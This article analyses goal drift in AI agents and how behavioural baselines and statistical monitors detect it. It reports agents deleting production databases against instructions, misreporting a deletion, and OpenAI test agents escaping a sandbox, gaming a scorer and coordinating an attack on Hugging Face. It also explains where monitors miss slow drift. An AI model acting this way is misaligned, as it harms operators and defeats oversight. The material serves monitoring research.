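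Cao and colleagues also argue that chance alone can't explain the drift, because each model's rate varied by less than two percentage points over four repetitions. This is weak evidence, since an average over 648 tasks would be about as stable if drift were random on every task. Better evidence is that the same tasks kept producing drift. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 57 per cent chance of drifting on each task, about 97 per cent of tasks would show drift in at least one of four runs. Only 66 per cent did, so the model drifted repeatedly on some tasks and never on others.

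### What the model judges could establish

Cao and colleagues sampled 600 drifting runs, 200 each from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models, to find out whether agents overstepped for the sake of the task. Three other language models labelled the first violation in each run by majority vote. They classed 97.4 per cent of these violations as steps towards the task, 85.4 per cent with no sign of an error and 12.0 per cent with some sign of one.

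This is the most direct support for the sceptic, but the labels are weak. The judges agreed 92.4 per cent of the time on whether a violation served the task. Fleiss' kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These judges had a kappa of 0.045 and a $P_o$ of 0.924, which implies a $P_e$ of about 0.92. Judges who nearly always choose the same label will agree about that often regardless of what they read.

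The labels could be right despite the low kappa. If almost every violation was a step towards the task, the judges had few chances to show that they could recognise an exception. But the numbers could be the same if the judges gave the benefit of the doubt by default. Human labels on some of the runs could distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers report none. The judges' reasons for each failure had a kappa of only 0.085, so the split between 85.4 and 12.0 per cent is less certain than the total.

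The sample also covers only the first violation in each run. An agent that first oversteps to help with its task could still take up another goal later.

### Deviation that levels off

If agents keep their goals, their deviation should not grow without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They compared small open models with GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for goal-consistent behaviour. At each turn, both models read the same conversation, and the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens:

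$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The tested model gives token $y$ the probability $q_t(y)$, and the reference gives it $p_t(y)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions is zero when the models agree exactly.

In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, two reminders of the goal reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised a model judge's scores by 16 to 27 per cent.

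Dongre and colleagues explain the pattern as a balance between random disturbance and a force that pulls the model back. They fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

The change is zero when $D_t = -a/b$, which they call the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4. They take the negative slope $b$ as evidence of the restoring force.

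A negative slope can appear without any such force. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be about −1. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which would make the divergence swing more widely each turn instead of settling. The paper also reports that the equilibrium consistently fell with reminders, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

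The safest conclusion is that divergence did not grow over eight to ten turns in these models. That is too short a test for an agent that works for hundreds of steps. Constant divergence also doesn't show that a model has kept its goal. If the shop's agent switched entirely to the checkout at step 50, its divergence from a reference agent that stayed on the invoices could be constant from then on.

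### Errors without a direction

An agent may also leave its task without heading anywhere in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate systematic error from random inconsistency by running a model many times on the same task. They divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the results around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

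Suppose the shop's agent attempts the invoice repair ten times and one test passes seven times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. The squared bias is $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the error is 0.30 and the incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. If the test failed every time, the incoherence would be 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Task difficulty can't fully explain this pattern, even though harder tasks take longer, because among runs of the same programming task, those with more actions than the median were more incoherent, although their average scores were similar. Larger Qwen3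 models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

The paper predicts that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. The evidence about drift is less direct. The programming score records only which tests pass, so twenty runs that fail the same test in twenty different ways count as a consistent error. A consistent error can also come from a repeated misreading instead of a wrong goal. Variance measures differences between runs, so it doesn't show what happened within each one. If the shop's agent worked steadily on the checkout in one run and on the documentation in the next, it would score as incoherent despite having a clear new goal each time.

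Incoherence also poorly explains the results of the main drift experiments. The trading agents moved towards the stocks that their earlier behaviour or the emails favoured, and Cao and colleagues' agents repeatedly overstepped on the same tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect systematic error to matter more where training rewards the wrong thing, and they believe this was not a significant problem in their own tasks.

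### What the agents in real incidents were trying to do

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to Cisco, the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes, and it later wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco calls this excessive agency because the agent ignored a stop condition, but does not explain what the agent was trying to achieve. Cisco's account is consistent with overreach, a lost instruction or incoherence, and contains no sign of a competing goal.

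The deletion at the company PocketOS in 2026 looks more clearly like overreach. Michael Vallas, of the security firm Goldilock Secure, writes that the agent was trying to fix an apparent configuration or credential problem. It found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, then wiped the customer database and its backups in nine seconds. On this account, the agent was still working on its task. But Vallas cites no log or investigation, so what the agent was trying to do is less certain than the deletion itself.

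The best-documented case is harder for the sceptic to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to exploit known security flaws. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Explanations of the motive changed as more evidence came out. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to take the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives they are given. In its August technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests.

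Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research reached a more specific conclusion after examining about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, and many agents were already confident that theirs was one of them. They could produce the code that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to reject it if they had obtained it another way, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

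Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an extended form of reward hacking, and Cisco classes it as reward hacking combined with excessive agency. Misreading can't explain the attack, because the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the intended flaw and the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. Incoherence can't explain it either, because about 700 agents coordinated the attack through an unsanctioned message board.

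Some agents' behaviour doesn't fit reward hacking either. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that gives up its own score for the group is pursuing neither its assigned task nor the appearance of success on it. These agents often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some agents believed they could no longer score anyway. But having little to lose doesn't explain why they helped. The investigators found that agents expected the research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some may also have taken other agents' requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

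OpenAI reports that in May 2026, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file left a note asking others to upload it. That request served the agent's own task, whereas by July some agents were working for the group in ways that set back their own tasks. These were different runs, so they don't show one agent's goal changing. The research model behind most of the July attack had also gone through training while the earlier message board existed, which may have taught it to rely on such a board.

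Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts with AI agents, which often adopted the perspective of the agent under review without questioning it. The resulting account of the reviewed agents' motives may be too charitable. Model judges with the same habit would too readily accept that a forbidden step was meant to help with the task. This is another reason to doubt the 85.4 per cent figure in Cao and colleagues' sample.

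### When overreach turns into a new goal

Overreach and a new goal can also be stages of the same failure. The Japanese trade site @IT, drawing on a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, distinguishes an agent that keeps its goal but takes a wider range of actions from one that optimises something its operator did not intend, and says a single incident can involve both.

The shop's agent could easily pass from one to the other. It edits a shared library to fix the rounding error, and the edit breaks a checkout test. It repairs the test, notices a slow function nearby and improves that too. Each step follows from the one before, but after a hundred steps the agent's context is full of checkout work, and it may then continue that work by copying what it has already done. A reviewer who looked only at the first violation would class it as a step towards the task.

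There is little evidence yet that this progression is common. In Cao and colleagues' runs, agents usually gathered too much data early on and widened the task or continued it for too long later. But collecting too much data only weakly predicted the other kinds of overstepping, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.15.

Whether the agent's goal changed may not matter to the people affected. If an agent deletes a customer database, the database is gone whether the agent was fixing a credential or pursuing something else. Cao and colleagues linked drift most often to the European Union's rule against processing more personal data than necessary, which also applies regardless of the agent's goal. Narrower permissions would limit the damage whether or not the goal changed. The distinction does matter for other fixes, because restating the goal doesn't help if the agent was still pursuing it.

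The most informative test is whether the agent continues its extra work when that work can no longer help the assigned task. An engineer could copy the shop agent's run at the point where it turned to the checkout code, make that code irrelevant to the invoices, and let several copies continue.

| Explanation | Expected behaviour of the copies |
|---|---|
| Overreach | They leave the checkout and return to the invoices |
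| Misreading | They continue until the operator clarifies the task |
| Incoherence | They do different things |
| New goal | Most continue with the checkout, even at the invoices' expense |

The engineer should change the code before clarifying the task, because a reminder might also correct an agent that had taken up a new goal. If the agent keeps working on the checkout after the code change, it may have either misread the task or taken up a new goal. Restating the task clearly could distinguish these two explanations only if the agent acknowledged the restatement and still kept working on the checkout.

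The trading simulation already meets the main condition, because no stock serves both goals. An agent told to minimise emissions can't be buying polluting companies to further that goal, so overreach doesn't explain its drift.

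## How a behavioural baseline is built and compared

An engineer has to notice that the shop's agent turned to the checkout before investigating why. Nobody reads every trajectory of an agent that works all day, so operators can have a program compare each run with a behavioural baseline.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this kind of monitoring to change-point detection, a branch of statistics that goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Measurements follow one distribution while a system works normally and another after something changes. A good detector raises an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. These aims conflict because a more sensitive detector also reacts to more harmless variation.

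### From known-good runs to an alarm

The operator first chooses runs known to be good. For the shop's agent, this means checking that the agent corrected the invoices in each run and didn't spend part of the run on something else. The runs should also cover the normal range of work, since a baseline built only from quiet weeks would make a busy month-end look like drift.

An agent's earliest behaviour can serve as the baseline, but it may already be degraded. In the long dialogues studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance began to decline at the first turn, so a baseline built from the early turns would already include some of the decline.

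Next, the operator turns each run into numbers, or features.

| Feature | How to measure it | What a turn to the checkout might change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool shares | The proportion of calls that go to each tool | Perhaps nothing, since both jobs involve reading, editing and testing |
| Order of calls | The number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of calls into another | More searching before the first edit |
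| Data touched | The share of reads and edits in each folder | More activity in the checkout folder |
| Run length | Steps, minutes or tokens | Longer runs |
| Refusals | How often the agent declines a request or stops to ask permission | Fewer questions, if the agent no longer seeks approval |

The share of calls that go to each tool is easy to record, but it is a better indicator of an agent's methods than of its goal. An agent that repairs invoices and one that speeds up the checkout could use the same tools in the same proportions, but the folders they edit would immediately distinguish them.

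The operator then measures how much the features vary when nothing is wrong. For example, the shop could build its baseline from 40 good runs and compare another 20 good runs with it, one at a time. If it sets the threshold at the largest of those 20 differences, and the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, a new run has about a 1 in 21 chance of being flagged. The shop would need more good runs to justify a threshold that flags fewer normal runs.

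Finally, somebody has to review the alarms. The agent may have drifted, but *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* also lists changes in the prompts, the model, the tools and users' feedback as possible sources of a shift. A broken search tool, for example, could make the shop's agent repeat calls without any change of goal. If the reviewer finds the new behaviour legitimate, those runs can join the baseline, but runs that contain drift have to stay out, or the program will start treating drift as normal.

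### A run without pressure, or the agent's own past

A *controlled baseline* is built by running the same task under conditions that should not cause drift. In the stock-trading experiments, agents that received no hostile emails provided the baseline for agents under pressure. If the pressure is the only difference between the runs, it must have caused any consistent difference in behaviour.

This works well in a laboratory. In a live system, the operator may not know what pressure to remove and may be unable to repeat the task. A controlled baseline can also hide unprompted drift. If an agent drifts after 200 steps with or without pressure, it will do so in both runs, and comparing them will show no difference. To detect this kind of drift, the operator would have to compare late steps with early ones, or with a run that restarts from an empty context.

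A *historical baseline* comes from the agent's own earlier work. It needs no second run and no theory about what might cause drift, so it suits monitoring in deployment. But the agent's tasks, tools and customers also change over time, and the comparison mixes the effects of those changes with the effects of drift.

The operator also has to decide whether the historical baseline should stay fixed or move forward. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two in a simulation. They used control charts, which factories use to monitor production. If the reference measurements have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chart raises an alarm when a new measurement $x$ satisfies

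$$|x-\mu| > k\sigma,$$

where a smaller $k$ makes the chart more sensitive. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a measurement from the average.

Their simulation contained five agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. With limits fixed from an early period, the chart raised repeated alarms while the agents were updating their knowledge as intended. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms.

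The moving limits, by contrast, could miss slow change. Helm and colleagues made one agent replace its real answers with a planted phrase, up to 75 per cent of the time. When the rate reached that level within ten steps, the chart clearly detected the change. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the measurements stayed mostly inside them. The change was sabotage, but gradual drift without an attacker would move the limits in the same way. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow change.

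They dealt with changing tasks by asking the agents the same questions at every step. The shop could similarly give its agent a sample invoice with a known error every Monday. Because the task would stay the same, differences between weeks would be easier to interpret. However, a short test that starts from an empty context can't reveal drift that takes hundreds of steps to build up.

Even a carefully checked baseline becomes outdated. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review 240 documented testing practices and argue that an agent with memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. They therefore count renewed baselines and goal-drift detection among the evidence that testers can gather only in deployment.

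### Comparing tool shares and timings

An agent with several jobs may need several baselines. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the bank Barclays for supervising running agents, keeps a separate baseline for each goal. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes repairs invoices and sometimes writes documentation. A single baseline would mix the two, so a repair session that had turned into documentation work might look normal. MI9 would compare that session only with other repairs.

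The framework therefore has to identify the agent's current goal. MI9 checks any goal the agent announces against both its behaviour and outside context before adopting a new baseline. The outside context matters more if an agent has drifted to checkout work and announces that as its new goal, because its behaviour would match the announcement. The operator's record of assigned tasks would show that nobody had asked for checkout work.

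MI9 compares the frequencies of tools and other events with Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, but it compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If $p_i$ is the baseline share of tool $i$ and $q_i$ is its new share, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

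The result ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no tool in common. Using the midpoint keeps the result finite when the agent calls a tool that never appears in the baseline. An ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline would be infinite in that case.

Suppose 60 per cent of the shop agent's calls normally read files, 30 per cent search and 10 per cent write. In a new window, meaning a stretch of consecutive calls, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The midpoint is 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The baseline's divergence from the midpoint is

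$$0.6\log_2 1.2 + 0.3\log_2 1 + 0.1\log_2 0.5 \approx 0.058,$$

and the new window's is

$$0.4\log_2 0.8 + 0.3\log_2 1 + 0.3\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.047.$$

Their average is about 0.052 bits. To interpret this number, the operator needs to know how much normal windows differ from one another. A difference of 0.052 bits deserves attention if normal windows seldom differ by more than 0.01, but it is unremarkable if they often differ by 0.08.

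Much of that normal spread depends on window length. If each call were an independent draw from the same distribution, two windows of 20 calls would differ by at least 0.052 bits roughly a quarter of the time. For two windows of 200 calls, the chance would be less than one in a million. Real windows will usually vary more than this because an agent's calls aren't independent; one search often leads to several reads. Measuring the spread on good runs accounts for this extra variation.

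For measurements such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the values rather than their size. Suppose five normal repairs took 10, 12, 13, 15 and 18 minutes, and four new ones took 14, 19, 21 and 25. The new repair is longer in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of a new and a normal repair. If nothing had changed, we would expect 10. A result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the difference narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard.

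Because the test uses only the order, one run that took nine hours would count no more than one that took 25 minutes. This suits timings, which often include a few extreme values. But the test mainly detects a general shift up or down. If half the shop agent's runs became much shorter and the other half much longer, it might not detect the change.

### Combining many features

An agent's features often vary together, and a new combination can be suspicious even when each feature looks normal by itself. For example, longer repairs usually involve more tool calls. If the shop's agent started making more calls in less time, it might have stopped running the slow invoice tests.

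Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, compares whole sets of features to find out whether an agent has changed after an update to its prompt, model or tools. AgentAssay turns each run into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers. They cover tool shares, the length and structure of the run, the output, the types of action, errors and recoveries, and cost. It then applies Hotelling's $T^2$ test to the average fingerprints of the old and new versions:

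$$T^2=\frac{\mathbf d^{\top}\mathbf S^{-1}\mathbf d}{1/n_{\text{old}}+1/n_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $\mathbf d$ is the difference between the average fingerprint of the $n_{\text{old}}$ baseline runs and that of the $n_{\text{new}}$ new runs. The matrix $\mathbf S$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to differences that are rare in normal runs.

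Suppose there are only two features, the number of calls and the duration, with a correlation of 0.9. The shop has 30 baseline runs and 10 new ones, and the average number of calls has risen by half a standard deviation. If the average duration has also risen by half a standard deviation, $T^2$ is about 2. If it has fallen by that much, $T^2$ is about 37.5. The threshold at the 5 per cent level is about 6.7, so only the second change would raise an alarm, although each feature moved equally far in both cases.

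To reduce the number of runs it needs, AgentAssay first compresses the features into the few combinations that account for at least 95 per cent of their variation. This could discard the most useful evidence. If the shop's agent never edits the checkout in good runs, the number of checkout edits doesn't vary, so the compression would give it no weight. In any case, AgentAssay's listed features don't include which files an agent edits.

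The Agent Stability Index combines features more simply. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposed it for groups of agents that work together. It contains 12 measures in four groups, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability:

$$\mathrm{ASI}=0.30\,C+0.25\,T+0.25\,I+0.20\,B.$$

$C$ is the average score for how consistent the agents' outputs, reasoning and confidence are, and $T$ is the average for how consistently they choose, order and configure tools. $I$ measures coordination between agents. $B$ covers changes in output length, new patterns of error and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions of a workflow form the baseline. The program calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

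A weighted average can hide a large change in one group. If an agent's use of tools changed completely, so that $T$ fell to 0 while the other three scores stayed at 1, the index would be 0.75, which is still not low enough for an alarm. The shop's agent also works alone, so the quarter of the index that measures coordination would not apply to it. The limit of 0.75 is also fixed, regardless of how much a particular agent normally varies.

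### Adding up small changes

None of these comparisons reacts quickly if every window differs only slightly from normal. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. If $z_t$ is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above the baseline average, the running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-\kappa).$$

The test subtracts the allowance $\kappa$ each time so that ordinary variation does not accumulate, and it keeps the total at or above zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

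Suppose 4 per cent of the shop agent's edits normally fall outside the billing folder, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between sessions. The share then rises to an average of 6 per cent, one standard deviation above normal. A control chart with a limit at three standard deviations would raise an alarm only when a session exceeded 10 per cent, which would take 44 sessions on average if the variation follows a bell curve. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm after about ten sessions, because each session adds about 0.5 to its running total.

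Choosing the threshold is harder for agents than for factory parts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classical methods often assume a simple or fully known distribution for normal data, which is impractical for text from a generative model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) avoids this assumption by setting the threshold from runs without failures. The monitor records the highest total each run reaches and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the runs, such as 5 per cent, would exceed it.

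Dubey's monitor describes each step of an agent's run with 43 to 60 numbers. These fall into three groups, which represent the content of the output, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the agent's actions. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step, and a large prediction error counts as a surprise. The monitor keeps a running total of surprise for each group and compares the highest total with the threshold. A sudden change in actions alone can therefore raise an alarm, whereas averaging the groups might dilute the change.

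But a cumulative sum can add up only the deviations that the underlying measurement contains. Dubey reports that every monitor that relied on surprise at each step missed slow goal drift. This is probably because the network predicts each step from the agent's recent ones. If those have already drifted a little, the next step looks unsurprising, and nothing accumulates. The shop's CUSUM would avoid this problem because it compares each session with a fixed share of 4 per cent.

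Thresholds also transfer poorly from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set its detection rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model was tested on 18 dialogues with a scheduled change and 12 without. A CUSUM detected the change in 6 of the 18 dialogues with one model and 1 of the 18 with the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues with no scheduled change.

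### What the systems detected in tests

All 847 workflows in Rath's study were simulated. The simulation imitated how GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models behave in office automation, financial analysis and compliance work, and its settings determined which answers counted as correct. The task success rate was 87.3 per cent in stable systems and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones. This result depends on what Rath assumed about drift, so it can't show how often or how badly deployed agents drift.

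In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85, Rath's threshold for "detectable drift", after a median of 73 interactions. That median may partly reflect the method, because after a 20-interaction baseline, the first separate window of 50 is complete only at interaction 70. A quarter of the detections came by interaction 52, so some of the windows used for them must have overlapped the baseline or been incomplete. Rath gives no rate of correct detections or false alarms for the index.

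Marín and Chaudhary (2026) rely on Rath's median of 73 in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. They cite it under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", although they also mention that Rath simulated the workflows. Their system, RiskGate, uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare an agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference window. They leave measuring its performance to future work.

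MI9's published detection rate of 99.81 per cent shows almost nothing about how well it detects drift. The rate covers the whole framework, including permission checks and rules about the order of actions, and the drift detector has no separate score. One of the two rival systems in the test reached 93.98 per cent without any of MI9's components. Language models wrote the 1,033 test scenarios, the traces of the agents' behaviour and the logs that the three systems would supposedly have produced. A language model also scored the results.

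The scenarios were also poorly suited to testing for goal drift, which was not one of the categories. The largest groups were 362 harmless cases, 149 prompt injections and 148 attempts to extract information about a model's training data. Apart from 42 cases of reward hacking, the harmful scenarios were nearly all attacks or unauthorised access. Wang, Singhal and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0121 per cent, but they divided false alarms by the number of detections claimed. An operator would need to know the share of normal runs that raise an alarm.

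Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials using real calls to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The fingerprint comparison had a reported detection power of 0.86. A comparison of pass rates had a power of zero because every model passed every task in that experiment, leaving no change in pass rate to detect.

Power normally means the share of real changes that a test finds, but Bhardwaj had not yet introduced known changes into the agents and describes those experiments as in preparation. Some of the reported detections could therefore be false alarms. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate was a setting of the test and was not measured for the fingerprints. The reported power is also uncertain, since the paper's table gives 0.86 while the text below it gives 0.79.

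The trials were also short. GPT-5.2 used an average of 112 tokens per trial, about a paragraph of text. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the experiments did not include agents that work for hundreds of steps, where drift is most likely to matter.

Dubey provides the most direct test, because it used running agents and inserted failures at known points. The monitor detected between 66 and 86 per cent of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections of runs that contained them. It detected 48 to 100 per cent of looping cases, depending on the collection, but at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, perhaps because such an agent behaves much as usual.

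Dubey allowed for false alarms in 5 per cent of healthy runs, but one test produced them in 11 of 63, or 17 per cent. The monitor also needed a new baseline for each model. After calibration on Qwen2.5 7B, it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of healthy runs by Llama 3.1 8B. It ranked a failed Llama run above a healthy one 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Recalibrating the monitor on Llama's own runs raised that rate to 88.5 per cent.

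A monitor that ranks runs well may still miss most failures. On 1,882 trajectories from another project, the monitor ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 75 per cent of the time, but with a threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms, it detected only 4.8 per cent of the failures. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the failure, which left little time for evidence to accumulate. Goal drift usually continues for more steps, but the change must still be large enough for the monitor to detect.

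| System | Test material | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm and colleagues' control charts | Simulated agents, with sabotage inserted | Fast change detected, slow change mostly missed | Repeated with fixed limits, few with moving ones |
| *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, CUSUM | Model dialogues with scheduled changes | 6 of 18 and 1 of 18 | The researchers' simpler rule raised them in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 |
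| MI9 | Scenarios and logs written by language models | 99.81% for the whole framework, no figure for drift | No rate per normal run |
| AgentAssay | Real model calls without known changes | Reported power of 0.86 | Set at 5% |
| Agent Stability Index | Simulated workflows | No rate given | No rate given |
| RiskGate | No performance test yet | None | None |
| Dubey's monitor | Running agents with inserted failures | 66–86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five collections | Set at 5%, 17% in one test |

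The scale of Dubey's test is not entirely clear. In one place, the paper describes all 2,823 runs as using live agents with real tools, but in another it gives the number with real tools as 770. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash were small.

### Failures that nobody inserted

An inserted goal change is easy to score because it has a definite starting point, which drift that develops by itself may lack. None of these systems has a published detection rate for unprompted goal drift.

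Dubey collected 30 runs without inserted failures, at a setting that made the models' output more random. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, invented a number in three, and mixed in unsupported material in one. None of these failures was goal drift. The behavioural monitor caught one of the three invented numbers, and even after recalibration for the more random setting, it raised alarms in 36 per cent of the healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had given a final answer caught all seven unfinished runs, with no false alarms.

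Such direct checks need no baseline, because they compare a run with its task instead of with other runs. Dubey wrote two more. One recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required call. In the test where the monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and raised the 11 false alarms, the two checks together caught 96 per cent and raised none. They had an advantage in that test, because Dubey had written them after studying failures in the same runs. On 120 later runs, they still caught 93 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

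A language model can also judge a run directly. In Dubey's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all 21 inserted cases of goal drift, but only 55 per cent of all failures. It could compare the agent's actions with the meaning of the task, which a baseline of tool shares and timings does not capture. However, each check needs an extra model call, while the statistical monitor takes less than a millisecond per step. An operator could run the monitor all the time and call the judge only after an alarm, but the judge would then never examine slow drift that didn't trigger an alarm.

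For the shop's agent, a direct check could test whether the invoice totals are right. This would detect that the agent had neglected the invoices, whatever it had done instead. If the agent fixed the invoices and then spent six hours on the checkout, the check would miss the extra work, but a baseline that included run length and the folders edited would probably detect it.

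## Where behavioural baselines fail

A baseline of run lengths and edited folders can flag a six-hour run on the checkout only if the agent's normal runs resemble one another and still represent its job. Deployed agents often don't meet these conditions.

### Identical tasks, different runs

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so an agent may take different steps when it repeats a task. Earlier studies cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found that outputs vary even at settings meant to make them deterministic. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes this to how the provider's servers compress models, group requests and spread their load, which can slightly change the calculations.

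*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' behaviour varies when they repeat a task. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so all the variation came from the models. The tool sequences of two runs had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, based on the edits needed to make them match. The arguments the agents gave the tools, such as a date or a search phrase, had an average overlap of only 0.69. Fewer than 5 per cent of final messages matched word for word.

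These results favour a baseline built from the order of tool calls. Yagubyan suggests comparing only the first two calls with a reference run, because 60 per cent of the first differences between runs appeared in those calls. But the tasks typically took two or three calls, so most differences had to appear early. The shop's agent could pass this check and still turn to the checkout at step 100.

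The order in which an agent uses its tools, like the share of calls each tool gets, reveals little about the agent's goal. The folder names that would show it had started working on the checkout are in the arguments of its tool calls, so an operator has to keep the arguments that matter and ignore the rest. The shop could record which folder each edit touched and discard the exact search phrases.

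Averages over many runs vary less than single runs. When *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* repeated a database benchmark three times with each of three models, the standard deviation of the pass rate was between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. In *ARIA* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test car infotainment systems, 25 of 30 runs gave the usual outcome for their scenario. An average can therefore reveal a change that affects most runs, but it barely changes when only one run drifts. If 4 per cent of the shop agent's edits normally fall outside the billing folder, but 60 per cent do in one run out of 1,000, the average rises by less than 0.06 percentage points.

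### Agents that exist for seconds

Some agents finish running before they have any history to compare their behaviour against. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief gives an example of AI activity on a virtual machine that lasted 30 seconds. A security team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive of the security vendor Exabeam recommends asking whether behaviour is unusual for the specific agent, but nobody can answer that about an agent that runs only once.

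The operator can instead pool the runs of similar agents. If the shop starts a new agent for every batch of invoices, it can build one baseline from all the agents that share a prompt, a model and a set of tools. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs, without needing examples of misbehaviour, and directs people to behaviour that is much more common in one group. For example, if a model takes several tests and exploits a flaw that only one of them has, its behaviour on that test will stand out. But this comparison can't reveal a fault that is equally common in every group.

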